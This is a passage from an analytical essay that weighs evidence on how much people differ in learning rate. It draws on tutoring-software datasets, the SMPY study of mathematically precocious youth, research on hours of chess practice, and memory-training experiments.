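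Lee and colleagues made the records more comparable by keeping only the first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible in 20 datasets. The estimated spread in initial knowledge fell by a median of only 1.5 per cent. The estimated spread in learning rate increased in 18 of the 20 datasets, with a median rise of 118 per cent across all 20.

They also analysed short and long records separately in the nine datasets with enough of both. In all nine, the spread in learning rate was larger in the short records, typically more than three times as large. In a college language course, for example, the SD of students' slopes was 0.104 in records of up to ten attempts and 0.030 in longer ones. The initial knowledge estimates again showed no consistent change.

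A student's initial knowledge is easier to estimate than the slope of their learning curve because every record includes a first attempt. The slope depends on all the later attempts, and therefore on when the student stopped.

Lee and colleagues say that their results do not establish that students learn at very different rates. Ten attempts is just one possible cut-off. Short records come from an unusual mixture of students, including some who mastered the skill quickly and some who gave up, and estimates from little data are less certain. Their larger figures may be no more accurate than the original ones. But Koedinger's small figure depends heavily on which attempts enter the calculation, and the MATHia replication used the same method without checking for this dependence.

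They suggest another explanation that fits both sets of results. Students may start with different amounts of knowledge and learn at somewhat different rates, and both advantages may grow over years of schooling. Koedinger's data cover hours or weeks, so a modest difference in learning rate could look unimportant there and still contribute to a large gap by the end of school.

### From 1.2 to 2

The estimates are easier to compare if each is expressed as the learning rate of a student at the 75th percentile divided by that of a student at the 25th. Koedinger's published medians give a ratio of about 1.2. If the average slope is 0.09 and the quartiles are 0.018 apart, the quartiles are roughly 0.081 and 0.099.

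Skycak reads the same study as showing that students at the upper quartile of learning rate learn 1.5 to 2 times as fast as those at the lower quartile. The 1.5 comes from Koedinger's figures for the gain per opportunity, which are 2.56 percentage points at the upper quartile and 1.70 at the lower. Skycak says the ratio becomes a factor of two in log-odds, because progress is harder for students who are already doing well. *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, his article, presents the factor of two as something the study measured.

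His factor of two seems to come from adding those gains to different starting accuracies. Going from 75 to 77.56 per cent is a gain of 0.142 log-odds, about twice the 0.069 gained in going from 55 to 56.70 per cent. But 75 and 55 per cent are the quartiles of initial knowledge, and the students who start highest do not necessarily learn fastest. If the fast and slow learners both start at 65 per cent, they gain 0.115 and 0.076 log-odds, a ratio of about 1.5.

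The difference between 1.5 and 1.2 remains to be explained. Each of Koedinger's published figures is a median over 27 datasets, and the medians for two figures can come from different datasets. In a single dataset, if one student learns 1.5 times as fast as another, the slower student needs 1.5 times as many opportunities to improve by the same amount. But the medians for opportunities needed are 7.9 and 6.9, a ratio of 1.14. These medians don't give an exact ratio, but the students' estimated slopes imply one closer to 1.2 than to 1.5.

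Those slopes probably understate the real differences. When the model has few answers from a student, it pulls that student's estimate towards the average. This makes sense for estimating one student's slope, but it makes students as a group look more alike. One of the algebra datasets has 3,819 students with a median of only seven answers each, and their estimated slopes are tightly bunched. Lee and colleagues therefore used the model's estimate of the standard deviation (SD) in the whole population, which does not shrink in this way. The median estimate of this SD was 0.025. If learning rates follow a normal curve with an average of 0.09, the upper quartile is about 1.5 times the lower, which matches Skycak's lower figure.

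Limiting practice to ten attempts raises the ratio further, to about 1.8, with an SD of 0.055 and an average of 0.126. The average slope rises too, so the 118 per cent increase raises the ratio less than it otherwise would. The median ratio for the short records in the nine datasets is also 1.8, with a range from 1.2 to more than 4.

| Basis | Upper quartile compared with lower |
|---|---|
| MATHia topics, Simpson and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.3 |
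| Opportunities needed, Koedinger and colleagues | 1.14 |
| Median slope and interquartile range, Koedinger and colleagues | 1.2 |
| Gain in percentage points, as Skycak reads it | 1.5 |
| Spread in the population, Lee and colleagues | 1.5 |
| First ten attempts only, Lee and colleagues | 1.8 |
| Gain in log-odds, as Skycak reads it | 2 |

A ratio between 1.2 and 1.8 seems most defensible. All these figures describe learning from practice, so they leave out anything students learned faster during the lesson.

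Older educational research, including work by Benjamin Bloom and Maribeth Gettinger, often compared people by the ratio of the times they needed to reach a set standard. These time-to-learn ratios combine initial knowledge with learning rate. In Koedinger's data, the ratio between the quartiles of initial knowledge would be 3.6 even if everyone learned at the same rate. A large ratio is therefore weak evidence of a better learning algorithm unless the learners started with the same knowledge. Bloom thought that most students come to learn at very similar rates under favourable conditions, but Koedinger and colleagues note that he did not provide evidence for this.

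David Wechsler, the psychologist who devised some of the best-known IQ tests, claimed that human capacities in general vary by only small ratios from person to person. The tutoring results fit his claim only if the differences in learning rate are at the low end of the estimates. If each standard deviation (SD) multiplies the learning rate by the same factor, a quartile ratio of 1.2 means that someone three SDs above average learns about 2.3 times as fast as someone three SDs below. With a quartile ratio of 1.8, they learn about 14 times as fast.

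### What ordinary students reveal about exceptional ones

The quartiles of a normal curve are only 1.35 SDs apart, equivalent to IQs of 90 and 110. The argument from human differences usually relies on people much further from the average, such as von Neumann, and on gaps as large as the 100 IQ points in Davidson and Houlden's estimate. Extending the results that far requires assuming that people rank in the same order on learning rate as on IQ, and that the pattern in the middle continues to the extremes.

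The table shows how much faster a person 100 IQ points above average would then learn than an average person. As with the estimates of effective neurons, the result depends on whether each SD multiplies the learning rate or adds a fixed amount to it.

| Quartile ratio | If each SD multiplies | If each SD adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 | 7.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 1.8 | 18 times | 3.8 times |

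Davidson and Houlden's range of 3 to 10 times falls inside this spread, so the tutoring data neither support it strongly nor rule it out. Their range also concerns computation, while these ratios concern the amount of practice. Learning rate surely does not match IQ perfectly, and if the correlation between them is 0.5, the figure of 7.4 falls to 2.7.

Small differences between the quartiles of ordinary students are therefore compatible with large differences at the extremes. Skycak describes a boy he taught who got the top mark in an American calculus exam after doing about 400 problems. Pupils in Skycak's accelerated mathematics class each did about 4,000 and averaged 3.6 out of 5. The boy had already spent three years talking about mathematics with Skycak every weekend, so some of the tenfold difference came from what he already knew.

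The datasets contain very few people like him. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, so the 6,946 students should include about nine of them, spread over 27 datasets that often have fewer than 100 students each. A student who masters every skill in two or three attempts also leaves little data for estimating a steep slope, and cannot skip ahead in software that teaches in small steps.

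## Children who learned mathematics years early

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, let exceptional learners skip ahead. In 1968 he met Joseph Bates, a bored 12-year-old whose parents had arranged for him to take a computer science course at the university. According to *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016), Bates got so far ahead of the adults in the class that he kept himself busy by teaching a programming language to graduate students. In 1971 Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which followed more than 5,000 people into adulthood.

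### A university entrance test at age 12

School tests are too easy to distinguish between very able children, who all score near the top. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for people four or five years older. Almost all of them had already scored in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school test.

| Group | Years | People | Minimum score, mathematics or verbal (out of 800) |
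|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1972–1974 | 2,188 | 390 or 370 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 1976–1979 | 778 | 500 or 430 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1980–1983 | 501 | 700 or 630 |

Lubinski and Benbow, who later ran the study, report in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006) that children in the top 3 per cent had the same spread of scores as high school students. Few of the children had taken algebra, so Lubinski and Benbow argue that the test measures reasoning more than schooling at this age, because a 12-year-old has to work out what an older student has learned in class.

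That is plausible, but a child with no algebra lessons may have learned some at home. Families also entered the talent search voluntarily, and the first group came mostly from Maryland. A score at age 12 measures what a child can do by then, which depends on home teaching, interest and time spent as well as learning speed, much like the starting points in the tutoring data.

Lubinski and Benbow also say that the top 1 per cent contains more than a third of the range of ability, since IQs there run from about 137 to over 200. This is hard to reconcile with the modern scale, on which a score of 200 would be so rare that we would not expect anyone alive to have it. On that scale the top 1 per cent begins at 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at 156, so the cutoff for SMPY's most selective group is only 21 points above the cutoff for its least selective.

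### Years of school mathematics on Saturday mornings

Stanley's group began its first fast-paced class in June 1972. The group invited 31 children, most of whom had just finished sixth grade and had scored at the 99th percentile in arithmetic reasoning and in one other kind of reasoning. Twenty-one accepted, and a few others joined later. The class met for two hours on Saturday mornings. After nine weeks of algebra, 14 of the 19 remaining pupils did well enough on a standard test to move on to the next course.

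In about 120 hours of teaching, eight pupils finished all the mathematics that American schools then taught before calculus (George, 1976, *Accelerating Mathematics Instruction for the Mathematically Talented*). The usual course took four and a half years, which would be 675 hours at 180 lessons of 50 minutes a year.

Two Maryland school systems then copied the model. Montgomery County, on the edge of Washington, had so many able pupils that it could require a score of at least 600 on the mathematics SAT. Charles County, which was small and rural, accepted pupils with scores as low as 420.

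| Class | Started | Left | Material | Class hours | Usual hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SMPY class | 23 | 15 did not finish | All mathematics before calculus | 120 | 675 | 5.6 |
| Montgomery County | 54 | 13 | Second algebra course and geometry | 72 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Charles County | 23 | 4 | First algebra course | 26 | 150 | 5.8 |

The pupils had learned the material properly. In Montgomery County, 29 of the 38 who took the geometry test scored at or above the 99th percentile for high school students. Eight boys from SMPY's second class later took the harder of two national calculus exams, and all got one of the top two marks.

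A ratio of five does not mean these children learned five times as fast as others. Charles County's pupils had much lower SAT scores than Montgomery County's but a higher ratio, so the ratio does not simply measure ability. They also learned less thoroughly in geometry, where their average was at the 80th percentile after 26 hours. Schools set the usual hours for a whole class, including pupils who need a lot of repetition, so a quick pupil spends many of those hours waiting. Nobody taught ordinary children at the fast pace to see how many could keep up.

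The class hours also leave out homework. George considers it crucial and says pupils needed to do several hours a week. If the first class did four hours of homework a week for 50 weeks, its total rises from 120 hours to 320. The usual course then takes about 2.1 times as long as the first class if ordinary pupils did no homework, and about 3.4 times as long if they did half an hour after each lesson.

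Prior knowledge shrinks the difference further. Pupils had to show a good knowledge of basic algebra to enter SMPY's second class, and fewer of the boys than of the girls had taken a course in it. George thinks many of the boys had learned it outside school. Stanley said he aimed to teach children "only what they don't already know", and a course that skips familiar material will be short even for a pupil who learns at an ordinary speed.

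Selection continued inside the classes. In the first class, the pupils who finished in the fast group had averaged 633 on the mathematics SAT at about 13, while those who dropped out and those who had declined the invitation had averaged about 490. But most of the fast group took that test more than six months after the class began, so their average partly reflects what they had learned in it. By late high school the averages were 751 and 708. The gap had narrowed from about 140 points to 43, partly because the maximum score is 800 and partly because the others had by then taken the same courses.

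Comparing gifted children with each other avoids some of these problems. Lubinski and Benbow report that children in the top 1 in 200 can learn a full high school course in three weeks at a residential summer programme, and that those in the top 1 in 10,000 can learn at least twice as much in that time. Both groups volunteered and study full time, so their study time and interest should differ less than those of summer students and ordinary school pupils.

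The two thresholds are about 1.14 SDs apart. A doubling over that distance means that each SD multiplies learning speed by about 1.8, whereas the tutoring data suggest a factor between about 1.1 and 1.5. If the higher factor stayed constant, someone 100 IQ points above average would learn nearly 60 times as fast as average, well above Davidson and Houlden's range of 3 to 10. The doubling is good evidence that very able children can use much faster teaching, but it is poor evidence for any particular learning rate, because the abler children probably arrived knowing more and nobody has shown that the factor stays constant so far up the scale.

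### What the children did as adults

SMPY surveyed its participants about 20 years after identifying them. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for the top 1 in 10,000. It also includes a survey of people who had been graduate students in leading American science, mathematics and engineering departments. Doctorates here include degrees in medicine and law.

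| Group | People | Doctorate | At least one patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | | about 1% | about 1% |
| SMPY's first two groups | 1,975 | 28% of men, 24% of women | not stated |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 380 | 52% of men, 54% of women | 18% of men, 4% of women |
| Graduate students | 586 | 80% of men, 77% of women | 32% of men, 21% of women |

The last two groups were equally likely to hold tenured or tenure-track posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities, although SMPY had chosen one group by a single test before age 13 and the other already had places in leading departments. Duke University identified a separate sample of 259 people at the 1 in 10,000 level, who did somewhat less well. Of these, 37 per cent earned doctorates, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016).

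SMPY surveyed 1,650 members of the first two groups again when they were about 50. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by one of the children in the study, quotes their totals of 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents. That is an average of 4.6 articles each, though a few people probably wrote most of them, since research output is so skewed. About 4 per cent had tenure at a major research university.

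These children earned doctorates at fifty times the rate of the general population, but that is a poor comparison for judging learning ability, because children whose families enter them for a university test at 12 are likely to go to university anyway. Lubinski and colleagues list earlier studies of children in the top 1 per cent which show that opportunity matters too. The share of men with doctorates hardly changed, from 27 per cent in a study that began in 1920 to 30 per cent in one from 1960 and 28 per cent in SMPY. The share of women went from 4 to 5 to 24 per cent. Women's learning algorithms cannot have changed that much in two generations, so whether the earlier women earned doctorates depended mainly on what society let them do.

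Choice of career also distorts the figures, because even very able people seldom file patents in fields such as history. Women in the top 1 in 10,000 earned doctorates as often as men but patents much less often. Throughout SMPY, men more often took degrees in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, and women in the life sciences, social sciences and humanities.

Comparisons within the top 1 per cent are more reliable. Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow divided the first two groups into quarters by their mathematics scores at about age 12. The top quarter averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates in science and mathematics, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter. Everyone was found through the same kind of search in the same decade, so broad differences in schooling and social change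 explain less here than in a comparison with the whole population.

Sotala's figures for tenure, 3 per cent against 0.4 per cent, come from this comparison. Each quarter contained about 490 people, so the figures represent about 15 tenured professors against 2. Chance is unlikely to produce that gap, but the true ratio could be from about 2 to nearly 70. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that extra ability matters at every level, contrary to the common belief that it makes no difference above some threshold. Their data support this conclusion within the range of scores that SMPY measured. But the 12-year-olds in the top quarter may also have liked and practised mathematics more, and the comparison does not control for either.

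An early start might itself cause later success by giving a child years of extra progress. Swiatek and Benbow (1991), in *Ten-Year Longitudinal Follow-Up of Ability-Matched Accelerated and Unaccelerated Gifted Students*, compared SMPY participants who had moved ahead in school with others of the same sex and ability who had not, and found few significant differences at age 23. But Lubinski and Benbow report that pupils from the fast classes were twice as likely as equally able people to be on a mathematical or scientific career path in their twenties and thirties. Those pupils had volunteered for the classes, so they may already have been keener on mathematics. Starting early seems to affect when children succeed more than how much they succeed.

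### Working memory and interest

SMPY's main tests do not measure working memory, but some very small studies of child prodigies have. In 2012 Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach gave an IQ test to eight prodigies, children who had reached a professional standard in a demanding field. Their IQs ranged from 108 to 147, so some were not far above average, but all eight scored at or above the 99th percentile for working memory. A later study by Ruthsatz and colleagues of 18 prodigies, only five of them mathematicians, again found very high working memory scores.

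Eight out of eight is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the true share of prodigies who score this high could be as low as 63 per cent. More importantly, one child in 100 reaches the 99th percentile and hardly any of those children are prodigies, so high working memory may be necessary for such early success but is far from sufficient. Years of memorising music or working through calculations might also raise scores on a memory test. None of these tests measured how fast the prodigies learned anything new.

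The evidence on interest comes from larger samples. SMPY gave some of its 13-year-olds a questionnaire about their values, such as how much they cared about theory, beauty or religion. Lubinski and Benbow compared the answers of 432 people with the university degrees they had ten years later. SAT scores accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in whether people took degrees in mathematics or science, the humanities, or something else, and values accounted for another 13 per cent.

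A child's relative strengths also affect what the child pursues. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) grouped the top 1 in 10,000 by whether they were stronger in mathematics or verbally. By their early twenties, those much stronger in mathematics had 16 awards and accomplishments in science and technology and 5 in the arts and humanities. Those much stronger verbally had 7 and 13. Yet the verbal group had averaged 556 on the mathematics SAT before age 13, well above the minimum for the top 1 in 200. Many of them probably could have become scientists but preferred something else.

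Interest therefore explains a good deal about which subject a gifted child continues with, and probably for how long. Someone who works 65 hours a week puts in 44 per cent more time than someone who works 45, and the gap builds up over a career. It is easier to test in chess how far such differences in practice can replace talent. Interest explains less about the speed of the fast classes. In SMPY's second class, the mathematics scores of the five pupils who left after the summer did not differ significantly from those of the pupils who stayed, which suggests that wanting to continue is partly separate from being able to keep up.

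The children probably got ahead early because they learned faster, and because prior knowledge and the hours that keen children choose to spend added to that advantage. Greater working memory may well explain part of their speed, since a pupil who can hold more of an argument in mind will miss less of a quick explanation. If so, very able children may learn by the same rules as other children but with more working memory. A machine could gain the same advantage from a design that holds more information at once, perhaps with extra hardware, without changing how it learns.

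### Von Neumann and Ramanujan

Writers who want a more extreme example usually cite John von Neumann or Srinivasa Ramanujan. Von Neumann published his first mathematical paper at 18, and by 22 he had a doctorate in mathematics from Budapest and a degree in chemical engineering from Zurich. These facts are well documented, but the story that he could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at six comes from recollections, and he has no known IQ score. He was a banker's son with private tutors, and university mathematicians taught him while he was still at school.

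Ramanujan had almost none of this help. As a teenager in southern India, he worked through a book that listed thousands of theorems with few proofs, then neglected his other subjects so badly that he lost his college scholarship. He filled notebooks with more than 3,000 results, many of them new, both before and after he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct. He said a goddess gave him formulas in dreams, which does not explain how he learned.

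Expert teaching cannot explain both men's ability, since only one of them had it as a boy. But both spent an enormous amount of time on mathematics, and people remember them because they succeeded. Nobody knows how many children had the same early lead but achieved little. Terence Tao's case is better documented, at least in that SMPY tested him well before adolescence, before he was famous. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, at 31.

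## Chess players and the hours they needed to reach master level

Von Neumann and Ramanujan spent so much of their lives on mathematics that nobody can separate their talent from their practice. Chess gives researchers a better chance. Beginners know almost nothing about it, so initial knowledge matters less than in school mathematics. Federations also rate players on a common scale, the Elo scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should score on average

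1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Masters have ratings of at least 2200, international masters usually above 2400 and grandmasters above 2500.

Researchers can therefore compare how many hours different people needed to reach the same level. If training explains nearly all exceptional performance, those numbers should be fairly similar.

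### The case for practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson was the best-known defender of the practice explanation. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) argued that differences between expert performers come largely from how much deliberate practice they have done. They did not count playing for fun or performing for money as deliberate practice, and they assumed that more deliberate practice always improves performance. They argued that inherited differences, apart from height in some sports, affect performance only indirectly, through traits such as energy and temperament that make people more willing to practise.

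Their main evidence came from a music academy in West Berlin, where they compared ten of the best violin students, ten good ones and ten training as music teachers. By age 18, the best had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good students for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten professionals from leading orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by the same age.

The students estimated how much they had practised in every year since they began. They also kept a diary for a week so that the researchers could check their accuracy. Their estimates for a typical week were 5.2 hours higher than the diaries showed, though students who gave higher estimates usually recorded more practice too (the correlation was 0.74). One week's diary is also a weak check on memories going back to childhood.

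The group averages also don't show whether two violinists who have practised for the same number of hours play equally well. Students who improve quickly have more reason to keep practising, so the best may have practised more partly because they were already good.

### From 3,016 hours to 23,608

For *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) gave questionnaires to 104 Argentine players, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters, mostly at clubs and tournaments in Buenos Aires. The players reported how many hours a week they had studied alone, and how many they had spent studying or playing with others, in each year of their chess careers. The researchers used old rating lists to find when players reached a rating of 2200, and could add up the hours until then for 34 of them.

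| Kind of practice | Fewest hours | Average | Most hours | Most divided by fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 728 | 4,325 | 16,120 | 22 |
| With others | 1,612 | 6,727 | 14,196 | 9 |
| Total | 3,016 | 11,053 | 23,608 | 8 |

Total practice time is the fairest measure, because a player who learns mostly at the club needs less study at home. The slowest master needed about eight times as much total practice as the fastest. Some players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

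Leaving those players out makes the ratio too small. Suppose five people would need 3,000, 6,000, 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000 hours to become masters, and anyone who isn't a master after 25,000 hours gives up. A researcher who surveys only masters will find four of them, with an average of 11,250 hours and a ratio of eight. For all five people, the average is 18,600 hours and the ratio is 16. Slow learners may also give up long before 25,000 hours, or never join a club, so the spread in the general population is probably wider than among masters.

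Other problems make the ratio too large. It depends on only two people, the fastest and the slowest, and the gap between them tends to grow as researchers survey more players. The standard deviation of 5,538 hours reflects all 34 players. If the logarithm of the hours follows a normal curve, this standard deviation implies that a master at the slower quartile needed about 1.9 times as many hours as one at the faster quartile. Among any 34 people with that much variation, the slowest should need about seven times as many hours as the fastest, so the eightfold ratio is less remarkable than it sounds. The quartile ratio of 1.9 is only slightly above the range of 1.2 to 1.8 for students using tutoring software.

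Memory errors also widen the spread. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) cites reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 for people's estimates of their lifetime practice, so at least a fifth of the variance in their reports is random error. The variance in reported hours (on a logarithmic scale) was almost four times as large among all the Argentine players as among the 34 masters when they reached 2200. If the masters made errors of the same size as everyone else, a reliability of 0.8 would make about three quarters of the variance among them error, and the true ratio would be closer to three than eight. At 0.7, error would account for all of the variance among them. These figures probably overstate the error, since serious players may remember their training better than casual ones. Gobet and Campitelli argue that error alone is very unlikely to produce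 an eightfold ratio, but their argument doesn't show how much of the ratio came from error.

The players who never became masters are harder to explain in this way. Someone who reports 25,000 hours would have to be exaggerating more than twofold to have practised only as much as the average master. Campitelli (2015), in *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*, describes how much the groups overlap. More than 10 per cent of masters had practised for less than 2,500 hours, while about 3 per cent of players below the 2000 level had practised for more than 17,500. (These figures seem to count only study alone.)

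A few grandmasters have also reached the title very quickly. Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, hardly played until he was eight and became a grandmaster at 13. Campitelli treats such cases as evidence against the claim that experts need ten years or 10,000 hours. They contradict the ten-year rule but not necessarily the 10,000-hour one, because a child who spends eight hours a day on chess accumulates 14,600 hours in five years.

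### How much of the difference practice explains

In the Argentine data, total practice correlated with rating at 0.57, so it accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation. Hambrick and colleagues give 0.42, or 18 per cent, but in the original study that figure is for solitary practice.

Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies, with more than 11,000 participants, in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014). They later corrected some of their figures.

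| Field | Variation explained by practice, 2014 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

Random error lowers these percentages. In a separate analysis of six chess studies and eight music studies, Hambrick and colleagues corrected for it and got 34 per cent for chess and 30 per cent for music.

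Practice also explains a smaller percentage of the variation in performance when everyone in a study has practised a great deal, just as correlations with IQ shrink among university students. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara 2016) found that practice accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation among elite athletes, and this effect probably helps to explain why. The result is still a problem for Ericsson's claim that practice closely tracks differences even among elite performers.

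Ericsson replied that most of the studies did not measure deliberate practice. According to Hambrick and colleagues, he rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 analysis, including some of his own that he had earlier cited to support his view. They also found that he had changed his mind about whether a teacher must design the practice. Ericsson (2016) objected that 9 of the 52 estimates in the sports analysis were not pure measures of practice, and that the analysis left out two studies in which one-to-one training with a coach had correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 with performance.

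*Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a later defence of Ericsson's position, cites a new version of the 2014 analysis in which Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their stricter criteria. After correcting for measurement error, they found that practice accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variation.

It is risky to choose studies by criteria that one side of a dispute applies after seeing the results, but Ericsson was reasonable to raise the quality of practice. In *The role of practice in chess*, Campitelli and Gobet (2007) found that reading books and studying databases of past games were important for reaching a high level, whereas playing against computer programs was not. Counting all these hours equally in a questionnaire will underestimate what good practice can do.

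Even on Ericsson's figures, factors other than practice may account for nearly half of the variation. These include coaching, starting age and luck, as well as how fast people learn. The share that practice explains may also partly reflect talent, because players who win are more likely to keep practising.

### Intelligence and chess

If some people learn chess faster because their brains learn better in general, strong players should do well on intelligence tests. The evidence for this was unclear for a long time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* reports that children who play chess have higher IQs than other children, but only one of several studies of adults had found that players with higher IQs were stronger.

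In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled 19 studies of chess skill and mental ability. The average correlation was 0.24, so someone with an IQ one standard deviation higher should have a rating about 50 points higher. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults.

Intelligence may correlate only weakly with chess skill in adults because practice gradually replaces reasoning with knowledge. Ericsson and colleagues point out that experts remember meaningful material from their own field far better than other people do, but lose this advantage with scrambled material. A master's memory for chess positions therefore comes largely from what the master has learned. Selection could also produce the low correlation. Less able children have to work harder for each rating point and may give up unless they are unusually keen. In 2007 Merim Bilalić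 and colleagues found signs of this among 23 elite young players in England, where the more intelligent children tended to practise less.

Nemanja Vaci and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring learning rate. They followed the ratings of 90 tournament players over their careers and used the number of tournament games played as a measure of practice. With equal practice, the more intelligent players improved faster and reached a higher peak. This measure leaves out study at home, however, and the more intelligent players may have studied more.

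### Who wants to practise

Motivation can explain a great deal of achievement because keen people practise more, but it explains less of the variation in how many hours players needed to reach master level. A player who practises twice as much as a rival should become a master in half the years but after the same number of hours. Motivation changes the number of hours only if it makes each hour more productive, for example because a keen player analyses every lost game while another just starts a new one. This is plausible, but hard to detect with a questionnaire that asks only about time.

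Ericsson and colleagues expected motivation to matter because they thought deliberate practice was not enjoyable in itself. But the violinists they studied rated practising alone at 7.2 out of 10 for pleasure, above the average of 6.5 for all their activities, though below the 8.3 they gave to playing alone for fun.

Twin studies suggest that willingness to practise depends partly on genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in how much they practise, genes probably contribute. Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2014) studied about 10,500 Swedish twins and estimated that genes accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the variation in music practice. Ericsson's theory allowed for an inherited willingness to practise.

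He found a second result from the same twins harder to accept. In the sample as a whole, people who had practised more did better on tests of musical ability. But when one identical twin had practised more than the other, that twin did no better. The link between practice and ability therefore seems to come mainly from genes that influence both.

In the tests, people had to tell apart pitches, melodies and rhythms, not play an instrument. The result doesn't show that anyone can learn the violin without practice, but it does suggest that some of the ability that appears to come from musicians' training was there before they trained.

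Zach Hambrick and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2015) measured musical accomplishments instead, in about 850 pairs of American twins. Genes again influenced how much people practised, and they affected accomplishment more among those who practised than among those who did not. If practice were all that mattered, people who practised should have become more alike.

Motivation and learning speed are also hard to separate. A child who reads well may read more as a result, and a chess player who improves quickly may likewise practise more. Genes that appear to influence willingness to practise may therefore partly influence how quickly people improve with practice.

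### The Polgár sisters

In the most famous attempt to show that training can produce exceptional chess players, the Hungarian educational psychologist László Polgár and his wife Klára taught their three daughters at home, concentrating on chess. László believed that any healthy child could become a genius with early, specialised teaching. Susan and Judit became grandmasters, and Sofia became an international master. Judit began intensive practice at four, became a grandmaster at 15 and later reached the world's top ten, the only woman to do so.

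Three such players in one family can't be a coincidence. But the sisters shared parents as well as teachers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of training from those of genes for ability or persistence. Families who tried something similar and failed would also be much less famous. A Dutch chess sponsor reportedly offered to pay for László to adopt three boys and train them the same way, which would have been a much better test, but Klára talked him out of it.

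Judit's highest rating was 2735 and her sister Sofia's was 2505. At those ratings, Judit would score about 0.79 points per game against Sofia. Two children who start early and get much the same teaching can evidently end up more than one standard deviation apart in chess rating. This doesn't show that Judit learned faster, though, since their sister Susan has described her as a slow starter who worked very hard.

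### Coaching, starting age and learning rules

Few players have parents like the Polgárs, and the Argentine masters did not all have the same help either. Gobet and Campitelli estimated that a tenfold increase in practice with others went with 243 more rating points, and having ever had a coach with 168 more. If both differences were causal, having a coach would be worth as much as

10^(168/243) ≈ 4.9

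times the practice. Differences in coaching could then produce most of an eightfold spread in hours even if everyone learned by the same rules. But coaches may prefer promising pupils, and keen pupils look for coaches. Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of domain-specific experience on chess skill*, reanalysed an earlier set of chess data and found no support for the idea that formal instruction makes study more effective.

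Starting age has a clearer link with success. About 24 per cent of the Argentine players who started playing seriously by age 12 became international masters or grandmasters, against 2 per cent of those who started later. The link remained when Gobet and Campitelli compared players with equal practice. Burgoyne and colleagues also found a fairly small advantage for early starters after allowing for experience. Talented children may join clubs sooner, but Gobet and Campitelli suggest that young brains also change more easily in response to experience. If so, the same person learns chess by more effective rules at eight than at 20. That would be good evidence that the settings of the brain's learning algorithm matter, but it would not show that those settings differ between children of the same age.

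The chess data are reasonable evidence against the claim that enough practice makes anyone a master, but much weaker evidence that the fastest masters have a better learning algorithm. Among the middle half of masters, reported hours vary by a factor of about 1.9, or about 1.4 if memory errors are as large as the reliability of 0.8 suggests. Differences in coaching, starting age and concentration also contribute to that range, while including the slow learners who never became masters would widen it. These figures are compatible with a twofold difference in learning rate between ordinary and fast learners, or with almost no difference.

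## People who trained their memory

Memory training shows that one person can become more than ten times as good at a task without any sign of a better learning algorithm. The learning is also simple enough to follow almost step by step, whereas nobody can list everything a chess master learned between the first game and the title.

### From 7 digits to 79

In 1978 Ericsson and another psychologist, William Chase, began testing whether practice could lengthen a student's *digit span*, the longest string of digits that a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. Ericsson's *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, in Nautilus, describes the student, Steve Faloon, as a typical undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. An experimenter read him each string at one digit per second. The next string was one digit longer if he repeated the string correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

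*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that Faloon's memory span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He later reached 82.

*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes how he did it. For the first few days he silently repeated the digits, sometimes setting aside one or two groups of three, and recalled no more than 8 or 9 digits. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, and on the fifth he passed 10. He was a very good distance runner, and he had begun to turn groups of digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later, he turned groups that could not be times into dates or ages, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6.

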